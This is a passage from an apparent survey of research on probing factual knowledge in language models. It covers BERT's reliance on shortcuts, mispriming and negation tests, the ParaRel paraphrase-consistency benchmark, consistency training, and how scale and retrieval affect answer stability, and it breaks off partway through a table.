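The correlations alone do not establish this, because they compare how often BERT gives each answer overall. A model could know the birthplaces of a third of the people in a test and answer "London" for everyone else. Its answers would still closely resemble the prompt-only distribution, even though a third of them came from stored facts.

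The score on WIKI-UNI is better evidence of how much the subject influences the answer. A model that gave the same answer to every query in a relation would score 1.7 percent on average. BERT-large scored 16.5 percent, so it must have used the subject. Some of that success may again come from names that reveal the answer, since the procedure for building WIKI-UNI does not filter them out.

The influence of the subject also varies a lot between relations. Cao and colleagues found a minority of relations for which the prompt-only distribution predicted BERT's answers poorly, and they think this is mainly because the subject indicates what type of answer to give. That can't explain why BERT got more than 80 percent of capitals right even after the name filter, since narrowing the answer to a country or a region would still leave a long list of candidates. "Guided guessing" seems a fair description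 of how BERT handles birthplaces, but not capitals.

### Worked examples mainly teach the type of answer

Researchers often put a few solved examples before the query, as KAMEL does. Cao and colleagues gave BERT-large ten examples per query, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before "Steve Jobs was born in ____", and excluded any that contained the correct answer. The score on T-REx rose from 30.4 to 36.2 percent. The examples turned a wrong answer into a right one on 11.8 percent of queries and did the reverse on 5.9 percent.

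To find out what BERT had learned from the examples, they worked out the type of answer each relation requires. Wikidata records that Chicago is a big city and that a big city is a kind of city. They used such entries to find the narrowest type that covers more than 80 percent of the correct answers for each relation. They could then check separately whether BERT's answer was of the right type and whether BERT picked the correct answer from those of that type.

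Nearly all of the improvement came from giving the right type of answer. The clearest case is country of citizenship, where BERT-large had scored zero. LAMA's template for this relation is "[X] is [Y] citizen", and the answer counted as correct is "Japan", where an English speaker would write "Japanese". With examples, the share of answers that were countries rose by 84 percentage points and the score rose by 43. BERT-large must already have contained some information about which country to name, and the examples showed that the answer should be a country's name.

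When Cao and colleagues ranked only the candidates of the right type, the examples made almost no difference overall. The correct answer moved up on 33 percent of the queries, moved down on 31 percent and stayed in place on the rest. For birthplaces, the examples lowered the score by 6 points, although more of the answers were now cities.

BEAR gives the model a list of answers of the right type, which has much the same effect as these examples. Scores with and without examples therefore cannot be compared directly, even for the same model and facts. Cao and colleagues tested only BERT and RoBERTa, so examples may have a larger effect on the causal models that KAMEL tests.

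### One misleading word before the query

BERT also takes answers from text placed before the query. Cao and colleagues gave BERT-large a retrieved paragraph about each subject, and its score rose from 34.8 to 64.1 percent when the paragraph contained the answer. When the paragraph did not contain it, the score fell from 25.4 to 23.3 percent.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, misled the model by putting a wrong answer at the start of the query. For "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ____", BERT-large correctly ranked Moscow first with a probability of about 30 percent, followed by Kiev with about 20 percent. When they added "Kiev?" before the sentence, Kiev received nearly all of the probability and Moscow about 0.2 percent.

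They call this mispriming, after psychology experiments in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They used only queries that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its precision started at 100 percent. The table shows how many percentage points its precision fell.

| Text before the query | Google-RE birthplaces | T-REx, one-to-one | T-REx, many-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 11.7 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
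| An answer that is correct for another subject | 44.7 | 20.6 | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly | 99.5 | 30.1 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 98.4 | 28.1 | 41.2 |

Random words such as "Dinosaurs?" caused a limited drop in accuracy on these relations, so the extra word and question mark are not the main problem. But a single plausible wrong answer made BERT-large fail on almost every birthplace, even with 20 sentences such as "Good to know" between that answer and the test sentence. On the one-to-one relations, which include capitals, about 70 percent of the correct answers stayed correct.

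Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT mostly matches the query to similar text instead of recalling facts. But mispriming cannot show that a fact is missing from BERT. Names tend to recur within a text, so it makes sense for a model that predicts words to give "Kiev" a higher probability once it has appeared. The test is more useful as a measure of how far the model scores the right answer above the others. Alexine's birthplace scored only slightly above the runner-up before "Kiev" was added, and a person who had learned it would not change their answer to Kiev just because someone mentioned the city.

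### Adding "not" to the query

In their other test, Kassner and Schütze negated LAMA's queries. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61 percent in "Birds can ____" and about 74 percent in "Birds cannot ____". It also gave "Moscow" the same probability in "Alexine was born in ____" and "Alexine was not born in ____".

On T-REx queries, BERT-large gave the same first answer with and without "not" 45 percent of the time for many-to-one relations, 54 percent for many-to-many relations and 23 percent for one-to-one relations. ELMo 5.5B, an older model, repeated its answer 89, 81 and 57 percent of the time, respectively, so BERT was better at taking the negation into account.

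It is less clear what the model should say instead. Almost any city is a true completion of "Anatoly Alexine was not born in the city of ____", and people rarely write such sentences. For "The capital of X is not ____", BERT's top answers included "listed" and "known", which are sensible continuations.

Kassner and Schütze considered whether BERT had simply seen too few negated sentences. They trained a new BERT model on artificial text with equal numbers of plain and negated statements about 200 subjects, for example that a subject is good and therefore not bad. The model got 90 percent of the statements from its training text right but only 20 percent of new ones. After further training in which it labelled sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new statements correctly. BERT could learn negation, but predicting missing words was a poor way to teach it, at least on this small scale.

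A model that answers "fly" to both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" may still have learned that birds fly. But its correct answer to the first query may have depended only on how often "birds" and "fly" appear together, rather than on the query's meaning.

### Words that appear together in the training text

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to measure how much a model's answers depend on which words appear together in its training text. For example, BERT may complete "Barack Obama was born in ____" with whichever place appears most often in sentences about Obama, ignoring the word "born". A direct test would be to change the training text, retrain the model and see whether its answer changes. Because retraining a large model is very expensive, Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect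 from the text the models had already been trained on.

Researchers counted how often each subject and object appear in the same sentence of Wikipedia or a large collection of books. For each subject, they compared the object that appears with it most often to the second most frequent one. They wanted to know how much more likely the model is to answer with an object because it appears most often with the subject.

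For many of their queries, the most common object should be wrong. They wrote 194 templates for these queries that ask for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "[X] is not the capital of [Y]". BERT does badly on these if it still answers "France" when [X] is Paris.

To separate cause from mere correlation, they used a standard formula from causal inference:

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_z P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

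$X$ is whether the object is the subject's most common one, $Y$ is whether the model gives that object as its answer, and $Z$ is roughly how often the subject and object appear together. $do(X)$ means setting $X$ by intervention instead of only observing it. The formula compares cases with a similar $Z$, then averages over them. The effect is the difference in the result between objects that are the most common and those that are not.

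Elazar and colleagues also estimated the effect of the object being the most common one for the template, whatever the subject, and the effect of the exact sentence occurring in the training text. The first influence resembles the preferences that Cao and colleagues found. Petroni and colleagues had already raised the second in 2019, when they noted that the models least sensitive to a query's wording were also the most likely to have seen the query sentence in training. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

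| Model | Exact sentence in training text | Most common object for the template | Most common object for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 other BERT-base models, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

If an object is the most common one for the subject, BERT-large's chance of answering with it rises by about 20 points. The effect would be only 0.2 points for a model that always answered correctly, and 100 points for one that always gave the most common object. The 25 other BERT-base models differed in their random starting values and the order of their training data, so the result is not an accident of one training run. Exact sentences have a small effect, perhaps because sentences that differed only by a comma were counted as different.

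Averaged over those 25 models, the subject's most common object had an effect of 58 points for capitals and manufacturers but only 2 points for birthplaces. BERT uses the subject when it completes "Paris is the capital of ____" with "France", but it may do so because "Paris" and "France" often appear together. Dependence on the subject is therefore not enough to show that a model knows a fact, since the answer should also depend on the relation.

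These estimates assume that Elazar and colleagues accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can verify from the data. An object's overall frequency might affect both. "France" appears in many sentences, so it will often be a subject's most common object, and it may also be a likely prediction for other reasons. The true effects could be smaller or larger than those in the table.

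### Sorting the completions of causal models

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for these shortcuts in GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models from 2023. They were interested in earlier studies of how causal models recall facts, which often used 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and assumed that it recalled all of them.

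Saynova and colleagues checked each completion for hints that could have produced it. They looked for answers that overlap with the subject's name and, when the subject was a person, used a query about where the name is common, similar to the one in LAMA-UHN. To test whether the template alone could have suggested the answer, they replaced the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checked whether the answer was still among the model's top ten. They classified 510 of the 1,209 completions (42 percent) as probable shortcuts and 478 (40 percent) as probable recall.

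These numbers are rough. A hint in the query does not prove that the model used it, and a model might recall a fact it could also have guessed. On the other hand, random guesses could not be identified because CounterFact has only one wording for each fact, so the 478 may include some.

They therefore built new sets of queries with clearer examples of each kind of completion. They counted a completion as recall if it was correct without any of these hints, the subject's Wikipedia page had enough views in 2019 that the model had probably learned about it, and the answer was among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the query. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "Thomas Ong is a citizen of ____" with "Singapore". They counted an answer about a little-known subject as a guess if it appeared in the top three for only one wording. One such guess was "Russia" for "Sonar Kollektiv originated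 in ____", where the correct answer is Berlin.

One study tested for shortcuts by using invented subjects, about whom the models could not have learned anything. A model can still give the same answer across different wordings. GPT-2 XL gave Ukraine as the country of citizenship of "Serok Nuvrome" for six wordings, and Canada as that of "Balo Windhair" for five. The study attributes the first answer to the name and the second to the template.

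Saynova and colleagues then checked whether the models process these kinds of queries differently. They used causal tracing, which involves disturbing the model's representation of the subject, then restoring its internal state at one place at a time to see where this brings back the original answer. For recalled facts in GPT-2 XL, the most important place was the last subject token in the middle layers. For guesses, it was the last query token in the late layers, and for shortcuts, no single place stood out.

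When they mixed equal shares of the three kinds, the average result looked like the result for recalled facts, even though two-thirds of the queries were not recall. A study that treats every correct answer as recall could therefore draw a conclusion that is wrong for many of its examples. They also trained a small classifier that used causal tracing results to distinguish these three kinds of completion and a fourth, ordinary text that states no fact. It was right 72 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for chance.

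The classifier may owe some of its success to the choice of queries. The recalled facts are about real, fairly well-known subjects, while the shortcuts are about invented ones, so it might partly be detecting whether the model recognises the name. It may not work as well on real people whose names hint at the answer, which is the case that matters for LAMA. The models are also old, and the proportions could be quite different in 2026 systems.

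Even the hints are hard to list completely. Saynova and colleagues found 1,771 cases in which GPT-2 XL answered consistently about an invented subject and their filters detected no reason. It associated "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, for example, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer. Many of the other cases were queries about what country an invented town is the capital of, and the sound of the town's name may have suggested a country.

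## Measuring answer consistency across paraphrases with ParaRel

The tests in the previous section changed the facts, hid the subject or put misleading words before the query. Another test keeps the fact and changes only the wording. If BERT has learned where Dante was born, it should answer "Florence" whether the query uses "was born in" or "is originally from". If it answers correctly only with the first wording, its success may depend more on the template than on anything it learned about Dante.

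*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a benchmark that tests whether a model's answers stay the same when a query is paraphrased. It has 328 templates for 38 relations. BERT-large gave the same answer to two wordings of a query only about 61 percent of the time.

### Collecting the templates

ParaRel takes its relations from T-REx, the main part of LAMA. Elazar and colleagues dropped three of the 41 relations because they were poorly defined or mixed different kinds of entity. For each of the rest, they started with LAMA's template and added paraphrases from LPAQA. Jiang and colleagues had produced LPAQA automatically, by translating templates into another language and back or by taking templates from sentences that mention both the subject and the object. Many of the results are not real paraphrases,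 so Elazar and colleagues kept only the correct ones.

The ParaRel team found more templates by searching Wikipedia for sentences that contain the subject and object of a T-REx fact, and wrote others themselves. Two other team members checked every template and discarded those they could not agree on. Each relation has 2 to 20 templates, with an average of 8.63. In a sample of 100 template pairs, 41 differed by a synonymous word or phrase, such as "died in" and "expired at". Others differed in tense or word order, or used "owns" in place of "is owned by".

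Graduate students then compared a sample of the new templates with LAMA's, judging whether each pair of sentences, with subject and object filled in, were paraphrases. They agreed with the researchers on 95.5 percent of 156 supposed paraphrases and on 98.3 percent of 61 pairs that deliberately expressed different relations. Agreement was high, but only one student judged each pair, and students could reconsider any answer that differed from the researchers'. Elazar and colleagues also used the disagreements to correct errors in the templates.

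### One right answer from a fixed list

Elazar and colleagues measure consistency on 31 relations in which each subject should have a single object, such as place of birth, because two different answers cannot then both be right. When a relation allows several objects, a model can give different answers without making a mistake, such as naming Albania as a neighbour of Greece under one template and Bulgaria under another. The researchers compute the same statistic for the other seven relations but call it determinism, on which BERT-large scored 52.9 percent.

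LAMA counts only 25 of its relations as having a single answer, so ParaRel's 31 must include at least six that LAMA treats as many-to-many. Occupation, for example, clearly allows several answers, and a model that calls Marie Curie a physicist under one template and a chemist under another would count as inconsistent. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency of Language Models* that 280 of the 900 entries for official language were duplicates, meaning that the same subject appeared more than once. After they removed this relation and the duplicates in the others, BERT-large's consistency was still 60 percent, so these errors hardly affect the average.

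The model also has to choose from a candidate set containing every object that is a correct answer for some subject of the relation. Otherwise BERT might complete a query about a programme's original network with "tv", a plausible word that names no network. Elazar and colleagues argue that this restriction makes the task easier, so consistency would be even lower without it. That is likely but not certain, because a model that answers "tv" under two templates is consistent, but might name two different networks once "tv" is excluded.

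### Counting pairs that agree

A relation with $n$ templates has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of templates. For each fact, consistency is the share of these pairs on which the model gives the same answer, right or wrong. Averaged over the facts $F_r$ of relation $r$, this is

$$\text{consistency}(r)=\frac{1}{|F_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in F_r}\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k<l}\mathbf{1}[\hat{o}_k(s)=\hat{o}_l(s)]$$

where $\hat{o}_k(s)$ is the model's answer for subject $s$ under template $k$. The final score is the average over relations.

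Suppose a relation has four templates, and the model answers Amsterdam, the correct answer, for three of them and London for the fourth. Its accuracy is 75 percent. The four templates form six pairs. The answers match in the three pairs without London and differ in the three with it, so consistency is 50 percent.

Consistent accuracy is stricter and counts a fact only if the model is right under every template. In this example it is zero. It would still be zero if the model had been right under 19 of 20 templates, although consistency would be 90 percent. Adding templates can lower consistent accuracy but never raise it, while the share of facts that the model gets right under at least one template can only rise or stay the same.

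### How often BERT changes its answer

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on facts whose objects are single tokens in all these models. The table shows some of the results as percentages, averaged over the 31 relations. The scores in every column except the last count only correct answers.

| Model | Right under LAMA's template | Right under at least one | Right under every one | Consistency |
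|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 63.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 65.7 | 29.5 | 61.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 56.2 | 16.4 | 52.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 60.1 | 22.5 | 56.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 58.8 | 23.8 | 52.1 |

BERT-large scores 48.1 percent on ParaRel with LAMA's template, which is higher than its score on LAMA mainly because ParaRel has it choose from a short list of answers. It got only 29.5 percent of the facts right under every paraphrase, so it missed about two in five of the facts it had answered correctly with LAMA's template when tested with the other wordings.

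BERT-large gives different birthplaces for Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman, depending on how the prompt is worded. It correctly completes "Adriaan Pauw was born in ____" with "Amsterdam", but it completes "Adriaan Pauw is native to ____" with "Madagascar" and "Adriaan Pauw is a ____-born person" with "Luxembourg". LAMA uses the first wording, so it would count the fact as known.

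BERT-large is much more consistent on some relations than on others. Its consistency is 92 percent for capitals but only 44 percent for the owners of companies and other things. Capitals also held up well when researchers removed revealing names or added misleading words. BERT-large tends to be more consistent on relations where it is more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82.

To see which kinds of rewording change the answers, Elazar and colleagues used a program that analyses grammar to trace the path of words connecting the subject to the object. BERT-large gave the same answer 67.5 percent of the time when two templates differed only in syntax, and 78.7 percent when both the syntax and the key words matched, leaving differences such as tense and word order. These tests use different selections of templates, so their scores are not directly comparable with the overall 61.1 percent. Even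 the small edits in the second test changed more than a fifth of the answers. This fits their finding that BERT's hidden states at the gap group mainly by template instead of by subject.

All the BERT models were more consistent than RoBERTa and ALBERT. Elazar and colleagues suspect this is because Wikipedia makes up most of BERT's training text but only a small part of the other models'. In *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, Fierro and Søgaard (2022) found that multilingual BERT was as inconsistent as English BERT when tested in English, and more inconsistent in 45 other languages.

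### Consistency without knowledge

LAMA's baseline always answers with a relation's most common object, however the query is worded. On ParaRel, it scores 100 percent for consistency and 23.1 percent for accuracy, so high consistency does not show that a model knows anything about the subject of a query.

The same program scores 23.1 percent even on consistent accuracy, which also requires the answer to be correct. This is higher than RoBERTa-large's score and only 6.4 points below BERT-large's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since the program has to be given the most common answer in the test. Still, being right under every template is weak evidence of knowledge if the correct answer is a common one.

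A revealing name can also keep a model's answers stable. Hagström and colleagues looked at nine relations in which more than a fifth of the facts have an object that overlaps with the subject, as in "Nokia N9 is produced by Nokia". On those facts, BERT-large's consistency was 81 percent, compared with 55 percent on the other facts of the same relations. Rewording the query leaves the hint in place, so ParaRel cannot distinguish someone's stored birthplace from a good guess based on their name. (The reverse can happen too: for Yahoo! Messenger, BERT-large answered "Microsoft" under all three templates that Elazar and colleagues print, despite the name.)

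Models can become more accurate while becoming less consistent. Elazar and colleagues tested versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. The version trained on a million tokens was 11.2 percent accurate and 37.1 percent consistent. With 100 million tokens, accuracy rose to 22.1 percent but consistency fell to 31.5 percent. The first model was also much smaller, so the amount of text may not be the only cause. A small model that has learned few facts could be more consistent because it repeats a few common answers.

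Part of any consistency score is also due to chance. Suppose that a model answers "Antarctica" as often as it is correct in LAMA's continent queries, for a random 72 percent of places under one template and a different random 72 percent under another. Both answers will be "Antarctica" for about $0.72^2=52$ percent of places, even though neither depends on the place. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which measures whether models agree with their own earlier answers, corrects for this by rescaling the observed agreement $\hat{p}$ so that the agreement expected by chance, $p_0$, counts as zero:

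$$\frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

If $p_0$ is 0.52, an observed consistency of 76 percent becomes a corrected score of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. ParaRel does not make this correction. It would probably change the scores little for birthplaces, where the answers are spread over many cities, but a lot for continents.

### Right under at least one template

BERT-large got 65.7 percent of the facts right under at least one template. Elazar and colleagues use this figure to measure how much of the required knowledge the model "has", and they take the remaining third as evidence that the model does not store much of T-REx. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) similarly estimates the upper limit of what a model contains from the share of facts it gets right under at least one template.

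But more wordings also mean more lucky hits, and the effect can be large. Suppose that a model has no idea where someone was born and that each template produces an independent guess with a 5 percent chance of being right. With eight templates, which is close to ParaRel's average, the chance of at least one correct answer is

$$1-(1-0.05)^8\approx 0.34$$

With 20 templates, it would be 64 percent.

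Guesses from different templates are not independent, because the same model makes them about the same subject. On facts that it never got right, BERT-large gave the same answer for 48 percent of template pairs. If eight templates produce only three different answers, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, the chance that one of them is right is 15 percent, compared with 34 percent for eight independent guesses. However, 5 percent may be too low for many relations, since always guessing a relation's most common object is correct 23 percent of the time on average.

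Working backwards from the score gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If BERT-large had a 15 percent chance of correctly guessing each fact it had not stored, a score of 65.7 percent would mean that it had stored about 60 percent of the facts. If the chance were 34 percent, it would have stored about 48 percent. Nobody has measured the true chance, and the calculation leaves out stored facts that none of the templates brings out. The any-template score is therefore not a reliable upper or lower limit on how many of the facts BERT has stored.

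*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* also found that even the best single template for each relation falls well short of the any-template score. It concludes that different facts need different templates. That may be true, but lucky guesses would produce the same gap, because the model would guess correctly on different facts with each template.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) still uses this kind of definition, calling knowledge accessible if at least one wording of a question brings out the right answer. Among questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings but not others, the median share of correct wordings was 17 percent for a Gemma model and 13 percent for a Llama model. With 30 wordings, that is four or five correct answers. Thirty independent guesses, each with a 5 percent chance of being right, would usually give only one or two, so such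 luck is probably not the whole explanation. But a model that kept returning to the same few guesses could easily be right four or five times without having learned the fact.

### Templates that mean almost the same thing

A model need not give the same answer to two queries that mean different things. Elazar and colleagues call their templates "quasi-paraphrases", which need not mean exactly the same thing. One pair in ParaRel is "[X] is represented by music label [Y]" and "[X], that is represented by [Y]", but the second could just as well be about a talent agency. Another pair uses "is produced by" and "is created by" for products. For the Nissan Livina Geniss, BERT-large answers "Nissan" to the first and "Renault" to the second. Renault is wrong, but a product's creator is not always the company that makes it.

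The students' 95.5 percent agreement does not fully answer this objection, because they read sentences with the object filled in. "Claude Arrieu is native to Paris" is clearly about where Arrieu comes from, but BERT is given "Claude Arrieu is native to ____", which could continue with a country. People also use "native to" for plants and animals, which may be why BERT-large predicted Madagascar for Adriaan Pauw. Hagström and colleagues list this template among the unnatural ones.

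The scoring is also stricter than the definition of consistency. Elazar and colleagues note that a city and its country do not contradict each other as someone's birthplace. But the candidate answers for birthplaces include both "Glasgow" and "Scotland", and a model that gives "Glasgow" for one template and "Scotland" for another counts as inconsistent. Hagström and colleagues found 12 relations whose candidates overlap in this way. BERT-large was 51 percent consistent on these and 67 percent consistent on the other 18. The relations also differ in other ways, so overlapping answers may not explain the whole difference.

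Unnatural wording also lowers consistency. In six relations with awkward templates, BERT-large gave the same answer on 72 percent of pairs when neither template was awkward, 48 percent when one was, and 32 percent when both were. Unusual phrasing likely makes BERT's answers unstable in general. If awkward templates only expressed a different meaning, some pairs of them should share that meaning and agree, yet two awkward templates agree even less often than an awkward one and a natural one.

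A good language model might also respond differently to sentences with the same meaning because wording gives clues about the source of a text. Elazar and colleagues point out that Wikipedia and Reddit differ in style and may state contradictory facts. A model can then do better at the prediction task it was trained on by giving each style its own answer, but this would still make it unreliable as a source of facts.

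These objections explain some but not most of the inconsistency. BERT-large still gave different answers for about a third of paraphrase pairs in relations without overlapping answers, and for 28 percent of pairs without awkward templates. More than a fifth of its answers also changed when the syntax and key words stayed the same. Hagström and colleagues argue that a model should give the same answer when the wording changes slightly. That seems reasonable, since a person who knew that Pauw was born in Amsterdam would not answer "Madagascar", even if "is native to" seemed an odd way to ask.

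The problem also occurs without templates and in models other than BERT. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that, on average, models gave two or more different answers to 15 to 30 percent of benchmark questions when they were paraphrased.

### Training a model to be consistent

Elazar and colleagues also tried to make BERT more consistent by training it further. They penalised differences between its full probability distributions over the candidate set under two templates. Ideally, they would have penalised differences between its top answers, but the top answer switches abruptly from one word to another as the probabilities change, and training requires a quantity that changes smoothly.

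Let $Q_k$ be the distribution under template $k$. The difference between two distributions is their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if they are identical:

$$D_{KL}(Q_k\,\|\,Q_l)=\sum_o Q_k(o)\log\frac{Q_k(o)}{Q_l(o)}$$

The result depends on which distribution comes first, so the consistency loss adds both directions and sums over all pairs of templates:

$$\mathcal{L}_c=\sum_{k<l}\big[D_{KL}(Q_k\,\|\,Q_l)+D_{KL}(Q_l\,\|\,Q_k)\big]$$

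Suppose Amsterdam and London are the only candidates. If one template gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent and another gives 40 and 60, the loss is about 0.72. If the second template's probabilities change to 70 and 30, the loss falls to about 0.05. The loss would also be low if both templates gave London a very high probability, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

They combined this with ordinary masked-word training on sentences from the same templates, so that BERT would not lose its other abilities. The total loss was $\lambda\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_{MLM}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{MLM}$ is the masked-word loss and $\lambda$ weights the consistency loss $\mathcal{L}_c$. They trained BERT-base on only three relations (original language, original network and what something is named after), used three more to choose the settings, and tested it on the other 25. The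 table shows the results in percent, including versions with part of the method left out.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base before training | 45.6 | 58.2 | 27.3 |
| Full method | 47.4 | 64.0 | 33.2 |
| No consistency loss | 46.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 |
| Consistency loss over the whole vocabulary | 46.5 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| No masked-word training | 16.9 | 80.8 | 9.1 |

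Consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent on relations that BERT had not seen in this training, and accuracy also rose slightly. However, masked-word training alone accounts for nearly half of the gain in consistency and more than half of the gain in consistent accuracy, perhaps because BERT became more used to sentences of this kind. The consistency loss added about three points of consistency, a modest but encouraging gain, since it carried over from three relations to 25 others.

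The last row shows the danger of training for consistency alone. BERT reached 80.8 percent consistency, but its accuracy dropped below 24.4 percent, the score for always giving the most common object on these relations. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case with models that answer questions about medical images. A model trained only to give matching distributions for paraphrased questions learned to give the same answer to every question. Adding a loss for accuracy prevented this.

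Elazar and colleagues hoped that a more consistent BERT would also do better at other tasks. They trained it to answer questions from SQuAD and tested it on both the original and paraphrased questions, but it did no better than ordinary BERT on either. This may be because a model can read the answer to a SQuAD question in the passage, so recalling facts more consistently gives it little advantage.

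## Sensitivity to wording in larger and newer models

Since BERT, language models have become hundreds of times larger, and most now write their answers instead of filling in a blank. They are less sensitive to wording than BERT was, but rephrasing a question still changes a sizeable share of their answers, even in models from 2025. The improvement is hard to measure because the tests changed along with the models.

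### Scale and retrieval on the same templates

The most controlled comparison keeps ParaRel's templates and changes only the model. Hagström and colleagues tested four sizes of LLaMA, a family of causal models from 2023, on ParaRel*, their cleaned-up version of ParaRel with 30 relations and 21,830 facts. Each relation again had a fixed list of answers.

They also tested Atlas, a small model that retrieves 20 passages from a 2017 copy of Wikipedia before it answers. To find out what retrieval contributes, they ran Atlas without it and also ran T5-base, the model Atlas was built from. The table gives percentages averaged over relations.

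| Model | Right under LAMA's template | Right under every template | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 48 | 29 | 60 |
| LLaMA-7B | 67 | 36 | 67 |
| LLaMA-13B | 70 | 39 | 68 |
| LLaMA-30B | 75 | 42 | 70 |
| LLaMA-65B | 75 | 43 | 71 |
| T5-base | 39 | 22 | 59 |
| Atlas-base, no retrieval | 41 | 24 | 60 |
| Atlas-base | 80 | 42 | 74 |
| Atlas-large | 81 | 47 | 77 |

Within the LLaMA family, consistency rises by only about one point each time the model doubles in size. The increase from BERT-large to LLaMA-7B is larger, but these models also differ in training text and architecture, so size may not be the only reason.

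LLaMA-65B is much more accurate than BERT-large under LAMA's template, but its correct answers are no more likely to stay correct when the wording changes. It gets 43 percent of the facts right under every template, which is 57 percent of those it gets right under LAMA's. BERT-large gets 60 percent of the facts it answers correctly under LAMA's template right under every template. Consistency can still rise with accuracy, because on these relations any two correct answers about the same fact match.

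Retrieval helps more than scale does. It nearly doubles the accuracy of Atlas-base, which has 330 million parameters, and raises its consistency by 14 points, to slightly above that of LLaMA-65B. But Atlas can read the answer in Wikipedia, so its score no longer measures what the model has stored. Hagström and colleagues found that Atlas mostly retrieved consistent passages for different wordings, and that its answers agreed more when the passages did, but about a quarter of the pairs of answers still differed.

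Awkward wording affected all of these models by similar amounts, including cases where the object fits the sentence badly, as in "Solar Mass is named after Sun" instead of "the Sun". Some of LLaMA's remaining inconsistency therefore comes from awkward templates.

### Separating syntax from added information

Two ParaRel templates often differ in several ways at once. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConPARE-LAMA, a test that varies syntax and information separately. It starts from a plain sentence such as "Paris is the capital of ____" and adds the type of the subject, the type of the object, or both. The added information can be a clause ("Paris is a city and is the capital of ____") or an appositive, a phrase placed directly beside the name ("The city Paris is the capital of ____"). With 60 relations and many types for each, the test has about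 34 million prompts.

The models tested were the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and Luke, which is based on RoBERTa, so the results are for models of BERT's generation. The table gives P@1 on T-REx in percent.

| Information added | Form | BERT | RoBERTa | Luke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | plain sentence | 27.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Type of subject | clause | 33.6 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| Type of subject | appositive | 32.1 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
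| Type of object | clause | 36.5 | 34.0 | 34.8 |
| Type of object | appositive | 26.3 | 25.7 | 23.4 |

Adding the object's type as a clause raised scores by 9 to 13 points. Adding the same information as an appositive raised RoBERTa's score by 5 points, left Luke's almost unchanged and slightly lowered BERT's. Linzbach and colleagues note that these appositives tend to separate the words that express the relation from the gap, which may make it harder for the model to connect them.

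The gains are larger than anyone could expect in practice, because the researchers chose the sentence type that made the correct answer to each query most probable, which requires knowing the answer. Rewording also made the models miss facts they had got right with the plain sentence. They stayed right on 78 to 80 percent of these facts across all the versions with clauses, but on only 51 to 54 percent across all the versions with appositives.

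To test languages other than English, Fierro and Søgaard built mParaRel by translating ParaRel's templates into 45 languages with five machine-translation systems. Native speakers reviewed half of the templates in 11 of the languages and judged 16 percent of those wrong, but correcting the errors hardly changed the results. Multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, both averaged 43 percent consistency across languages. Multilingual BERT was almost as consistent in Japanese as in English (52 and 53 percent) but much less accurate (15 and 35 percent), partly because it often repeated the same common word. Removing the full stop at the end of Chinese queries raised consistency from 46 to 51 percent.

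### Worked examples and instruction tuning

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* tests many more wordings than ParaRel. The researchers wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times and reviewed the results by hand. The resulting dataset, MyriadLAMA, has 4,100 templates. It also varies the subjects' names and accepts several names for an object, such as "UK" and "Britain".

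The BELIEF scoring method picks a random wording for each fact and computes the accuracy, then repeats this 50,000 times to measure how much accuracy depends on the wording. It also measures consistency and overconfidence, where overconfidence is the model's average confidence minus its accuracy. For causal models, confidence is the share of 100 sampled answers that match the model's main answer.

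The causal models had no list to choose from. They received an instruction to predict the hidden word, with either no examples or four worked examples. The table compares the base version of Llama 2 7B with the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions. All numbers are percentages or percentage points, and the range is the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

| Four examples from | Version | Accuracy | Range | Consistency | Overconfidence |
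|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | base | 33.9 | 26.0 | 12.7 | −11.2 |
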